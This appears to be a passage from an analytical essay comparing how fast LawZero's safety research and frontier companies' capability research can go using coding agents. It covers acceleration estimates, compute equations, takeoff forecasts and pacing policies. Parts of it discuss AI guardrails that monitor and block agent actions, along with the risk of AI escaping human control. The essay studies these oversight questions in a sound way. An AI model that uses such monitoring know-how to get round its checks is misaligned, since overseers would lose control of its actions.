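None of this is a reason for LawZero to avoid coding agents. If it alone went without them, the Predictor would take 60 months while the companies took 12, and a lab of 40 people has almost no effect on how fast the companies work. The comparison matters more to governments and funders, who could pay for better research agents for everybody or only for safety work.

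### What the companies say about their own speed

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in mid-August agents in its research organization did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

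The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company doesn't give the figure. It points out that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so some of the increase may have come from extra chips. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest. People still set its research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

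Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. The estimate uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. None of that work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, which counts of agents and experiments don't show. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, data on computing and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and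 tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion. However, METR saw the redacted evidence and had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. A rough doubling on well-defined tasks is a reasonable but very uncertain working figure.

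Doubling a company's progress probably takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, makes the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each supplies half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, then methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

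0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as labour, labour has to speed up by about the square of the improvement in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the METR figure, Cotra gets a speedup of four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra considers her figure very uncertain, but it suggests that making researchers ten times faster may not make a programme ten times shorter.

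### Where LawZero could gain more

LawZero's small staff may be its best advantage. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at fixing the company's research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding them. Agents replaced help that OpenAI's researchers already had, but they give a lab of 40 people support it never had and couldn't otherwise afford. The *Athanor* agents brought a small open model up to the level of the vendor's finished version for about $12,000, which is further evidence that agents can help a small group catch up on known methods. But most of this gain comes early, because it shrinks once LawZero has caught up.

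LawZero's next experiments are small enough for agents to repeat many times, but companies also test their ideas on small models, and much of the evidence about agents comes from capability tasks such as the nanoGPT speedrun. The difference is that a convincing small model would be a finished result for LawZero, because it could persuade someone to fund a larger one, whereas a company still has to make its method work in a very large training run.

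A clear scoring rule gives LawZero only a limited advantage, because capability research has a score at least as good for agents to improve. Companies already use the log score in pretraining to grade predictions of the next word, and they can calculate it on almost any text. LawZero needs known answers to score the truth of statements, and it lacks them for many of the most important statements.

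Bengio also stresses that Scientist AI can reuse mainstream architectures and training methods. This saves LawZero years of work and lets it use any improvements other researchers publish. But AI companies get to use their own improvements first and may never publish them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Because LawZero also develops AI, this secrecy slows it along with Anthropic's competitors.

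Anthropic's computing figures are the closest thing to direct evidence that safety research suits agents. KSL reported that in a sample week in July, safety work got about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, but 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. This may be because safety questions are easier to hand to agents, or because people kept the largest capability experiments for themselves. Anthropic counted work as capability research if it served both purposes equally, so both percentages are conservative.

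### Where the companies could gain more

The Predictor's most important properties are hard to check, and agents are much better at problems whose solutions can be tested. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this makes AI research suit agents even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of proved conjectures is worth less to them than one powerful new concept. AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works, and agents can try thousands of recipes.

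This is a good argument about capability research, but it is unfavorable to LawZero, which is in the mathematicians' position. A company can adopt a recipe that raises its scores without knowing why it works, but LawZero can't adopt an objective just because a deception score improved, since its safety argument depends on how the objective works. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven math problems with a million-dollar prize) without that ability. The reply works if someone has already stated the problem precisely, which is often the hard part for Scientist AI.

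Capability research also has vague questions, such as which project should get the next large training run. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write. But a company can make a lot of progress between such decisions, because it has benchmarks for most of the abilities it sells.

The companies can also add computing power as their researchers speed up. Karthik Tadepalli uses this to dispute METR's figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips for testing them. Once Tadepalli counts that increase, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

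progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If agents make labour four times as effective and the lab buys no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1. If the lab also gets four times as much computing power, progress speeds up by a factor of 4. For progress to speed up by a factor of 5 with a fixed number of chips, labour would have to become about 19 times as effective.

In this equation, the percentage gain from agents depends on whether the number of chips grows along with the labour, not on how many chips there are to begin with. LawZero's supply is growing quickly from a low base, thanks to Nvidia and Canadian and German money, so it might keep up with the companies for a year or two. After that it would need another large grant, while a successful company can pay for chips out of its sales.

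Agents also cost money. In August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth a day, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth, at the prices outside customers pay. If all 40 people at LawZero used agents at the median rate for 250 days a year, the bill would be $6 million a year. At the higher rate it would be $70 million, which would use up all the Canadian and German funding in about three years. OpenAI presumably pays less than the listed price to run its own models.

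LawZero can't buy the companies' unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have more powerful models than the public does and run them with something like 10,000 times more computing power. The figure is loose, but both points are hard to dispute. METR's evidence of acceleration also depends partly on internal models, so anyone looking only at public ones would underestimate how fast the companies are moving.

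Capability research also benefits from a feedback loop, because a better coding agent helps a company build the next one. A better Predictor has no power to act and won't write LawZero's code, but LawZero can buy many of the agents that companies build. Suppose both sides start with a factor of 3 and better agents double it every year. The companies finish their 36 months of work in about nine months, and LawZero finishes its 60 in about 13. The gap is four months, compared with eight when the factor stayed at 3, because LawZero has more work left when the better agents arrive. If LawZero got each improvement three months late, it would need about 15 months. So the loop hurts LawZero mainly when companies keep the best agents to themselves, and the harm grows with the delay.

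Finally, agents may steer research towards topics that already have a large literature. In the studies of the speedrun and of Epoch AI's own work, agents mostly reused existing ideas. That is a reasonable way to improve an ordinary language model, since there are thousands of papers to draw on. But the theory behind Scientist AI dates from June 2026, and very little has been written about its training objectives. An agent stuck on the Predictor may therefore suggest a standard method such as reinforcement learning from ratings, which the theory rules out.

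Using coding agents could narrow LawZero's research without anyone deciding to do so. If an agent takes an hour to implement an ordinary method and a day to implement an unfamiliar one, most logged experiments will soon use ordinary methods. LawZero could test for this by asking several agents for 50 proposals each, with and without access to the theory paper, and having a researcher count how many would work only for Scientist AI. It could also reserve part of its computing budget for ideas the agents didn't propose.

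The lack of checks and the lack of chips seem the most serious of these disadvantages, because better agents would not remove either one. Both affect an early guardrail less than the full Predictor. A guardrail that catches common harms has a measurable error rate and can run on an existing fine-tuned model, so LawZero could plausibly gain as much from agents on that work as a company does.

### How soon AI could take over AI research

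How much the difference matters depends on how much time remains. In November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects AI to be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would take off within three years, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeoff above 50% and thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

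Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens when AI gets better but the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. In a takeoff, better AI would use the same chips so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect this. METR's result doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic's computing power was growing during the period METR studied. If Tadepalli is right about how much the extra chips contributed, the result is weaker evidence for Kokotajlo than it first appears.

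The speed-up LawZero needs depends heavily on the forecast. If dangerous agents were 24 months away, with the companies' own speed-up already included, LawZero would need to speed up development by a factor of 60 / (24 − 6) ≈ 3.3 to finish the full Predictor and six months of testing in time. For the early guardrail, it would need a factor of only 24 / (24 − 6) ≈ 1.3. If dangerous agents were 12 months away, the factors would be 10 and 4. If they arrived in 2040, LawZero could finish both without using agents.

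AI that matches the best researchers isn't the same thing as AI that escapes human control, so these dates are only a rough guide, but they do suggest what to build first. A factor of 1.3 is much easier to believe than a factor of 10, so on a forecast that leaves little time, LawZero should put most of its effort into the guardrail. On Erdil's forecast, it can spend more of its time on the theory.

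### Ways to help the safer side

Companies could give safety researchers early access to their newest models. In the example with the feedback loop, removing a three-month delay brought the Predictor forward by slightly less than two months. Early access would save more time if companies held models back for longer. But LawZero would then be using agents that few people have tested, which is another reason to keep those agents away from the Predictor's objective. LawZero could still use them to try to break the guardrail.

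Discounted access would help LawZero less than early access, unless it is running short of money for agents. If its researchers used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher does, LawZero could afford the bill, so a discount would mainly free up money for chips. Written permission to use the companies' models for this work might help it more than a discount.

Funding more chips looks more promising. By Greenblatt's equation, doubling a lab's computing power speeds up its research by about 37% with the same staff. Suppose Anthropic doubled the share of its research computing that goes to safety, from 6% to 12%. If the equation also holds for safety research, that research would go about 37% faster and capability research only about 3% slower, because safety research gets so little computing power now. Anthropic could also lend some of those chips to outside groups such as LawZero, which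 would probably make even better use of them if their researchers are waiting for computing time.

Another approach is to slow capability research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November, Anthropic took a first step by promising that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise in full and considers it hopelessly small.

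The wait favours safety research because the promise covers only capability research. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days, the newest makes researchers four times as fast as they would be without AI, and the previous one three times as fast. With a 14-day wait, capability researchers average 3.8 times their speed without AI and safety researchers stay at 4 times, which gives safety research an advantage of about 6%. A 60-day wait would always keep capability research one model behind and raise the advantage to 33%, still short of the 67% required in the race above.

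Only Anthropic's own safety researchers get this advantage, since LawZero can't use models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic could change that by letting outside safety groups use each new model during the 14 days, under the same security rules as its own staff.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay such measures would cause. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 14-day wait that lasted throughout an AI takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for Amodei’s proposal is based on the generous assumptions that the law starts in January 2027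 and covers every small improvement to a model.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has also delayed a training run. The delay is six weeks, longer than the 14-day wait, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run later with better methods.

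A restriction can also become less effective when work shifts to other models, as it did at OpenAI. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. The computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls arrive. A waiting period has the same weakness, because capability researchers can spend the 14 days running experiments with the previous model.

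Limits on the total computing power for AI research would close that gap. Lifland prefers such limits to blocking individual models until their developers improve safety, and Tadepalli's argument also supports them, since extra chips explain so much of the acceleration in that account. To avoid slowing LawZero, the limits would have to exempt safety research, and somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to relabel its capability work as safety research.

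In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's safety strategy as setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, rather than as a race to finish first. He also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, because it thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. If the project is right, neither a few weeks' delay nor somewhat faster progress at LawZero will be nearly enough.

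### Whether a good Predictor would speed up capability research

LawZero's success could also help the companies. A good Predictor could forecast which research ideas will work, and so save much of the computing power that companies use on failed experiments. If five ideas in 100 work, a Predictor that rejects 60% of the bad ideas and 10% of the good ones would leave 42.5 experiments and 4.5 successes on average. Each success would then take about nine experiments instead of 20, as if the company had a little over twice as many chips for testing ideas. By Greenblatt's equation, its research would go about 40% faster.

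LawZero's own research would speed up in the same way, so the loop it lacks at first might appear once it has a working Predictor. But a company with thousands of ideas to test would save far more computing power in total. Consequence invariance doesn't prevent this, because it governs only how LawZero trains the Predictor, not who asks it questions or what they do with the answers.

A better guardrail could also speed up the companies by letting people supervise agents less closely and so run more of them. KSL reported that in August, Anthropic's system screened more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. OpenAI paused some of its training this summer while it strengthened its safeguards, and it might have resumed sooner with a good guardrail. Some of that speed would be a fair reward for safer work, but it would be dangerous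 if companies trusted the guardrail to catch rare disasters that nobody has been able to test it on.

Companies could also copy the training method. LawZero wants to show that contextualized data and the new objective make a model more honest without making it less capable. If these changes also made models more capable, companies could use the data to train ordinary agents and ignore the rest of the design. They could even connect a Predictor to an agent with its own goals. LawZero can't avoid this risk entirely, because the results it needs to persuade companies to adopt the safe version would also show them what to copy.

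LawZero can limit what it shares. A guardrail only has to report whether an action is too risky, so LawZero could offer it as a service without letting customers use the Predictor to choose which training method to try next. It could publish the safety theory, the tests and the guardrail's error rates immediately, and take longer to release anything that mainly makes training more efficient. Outside reviewers would still need access to the Predictor, but there are few enough of them for LawZero to set conditions on how they use it.
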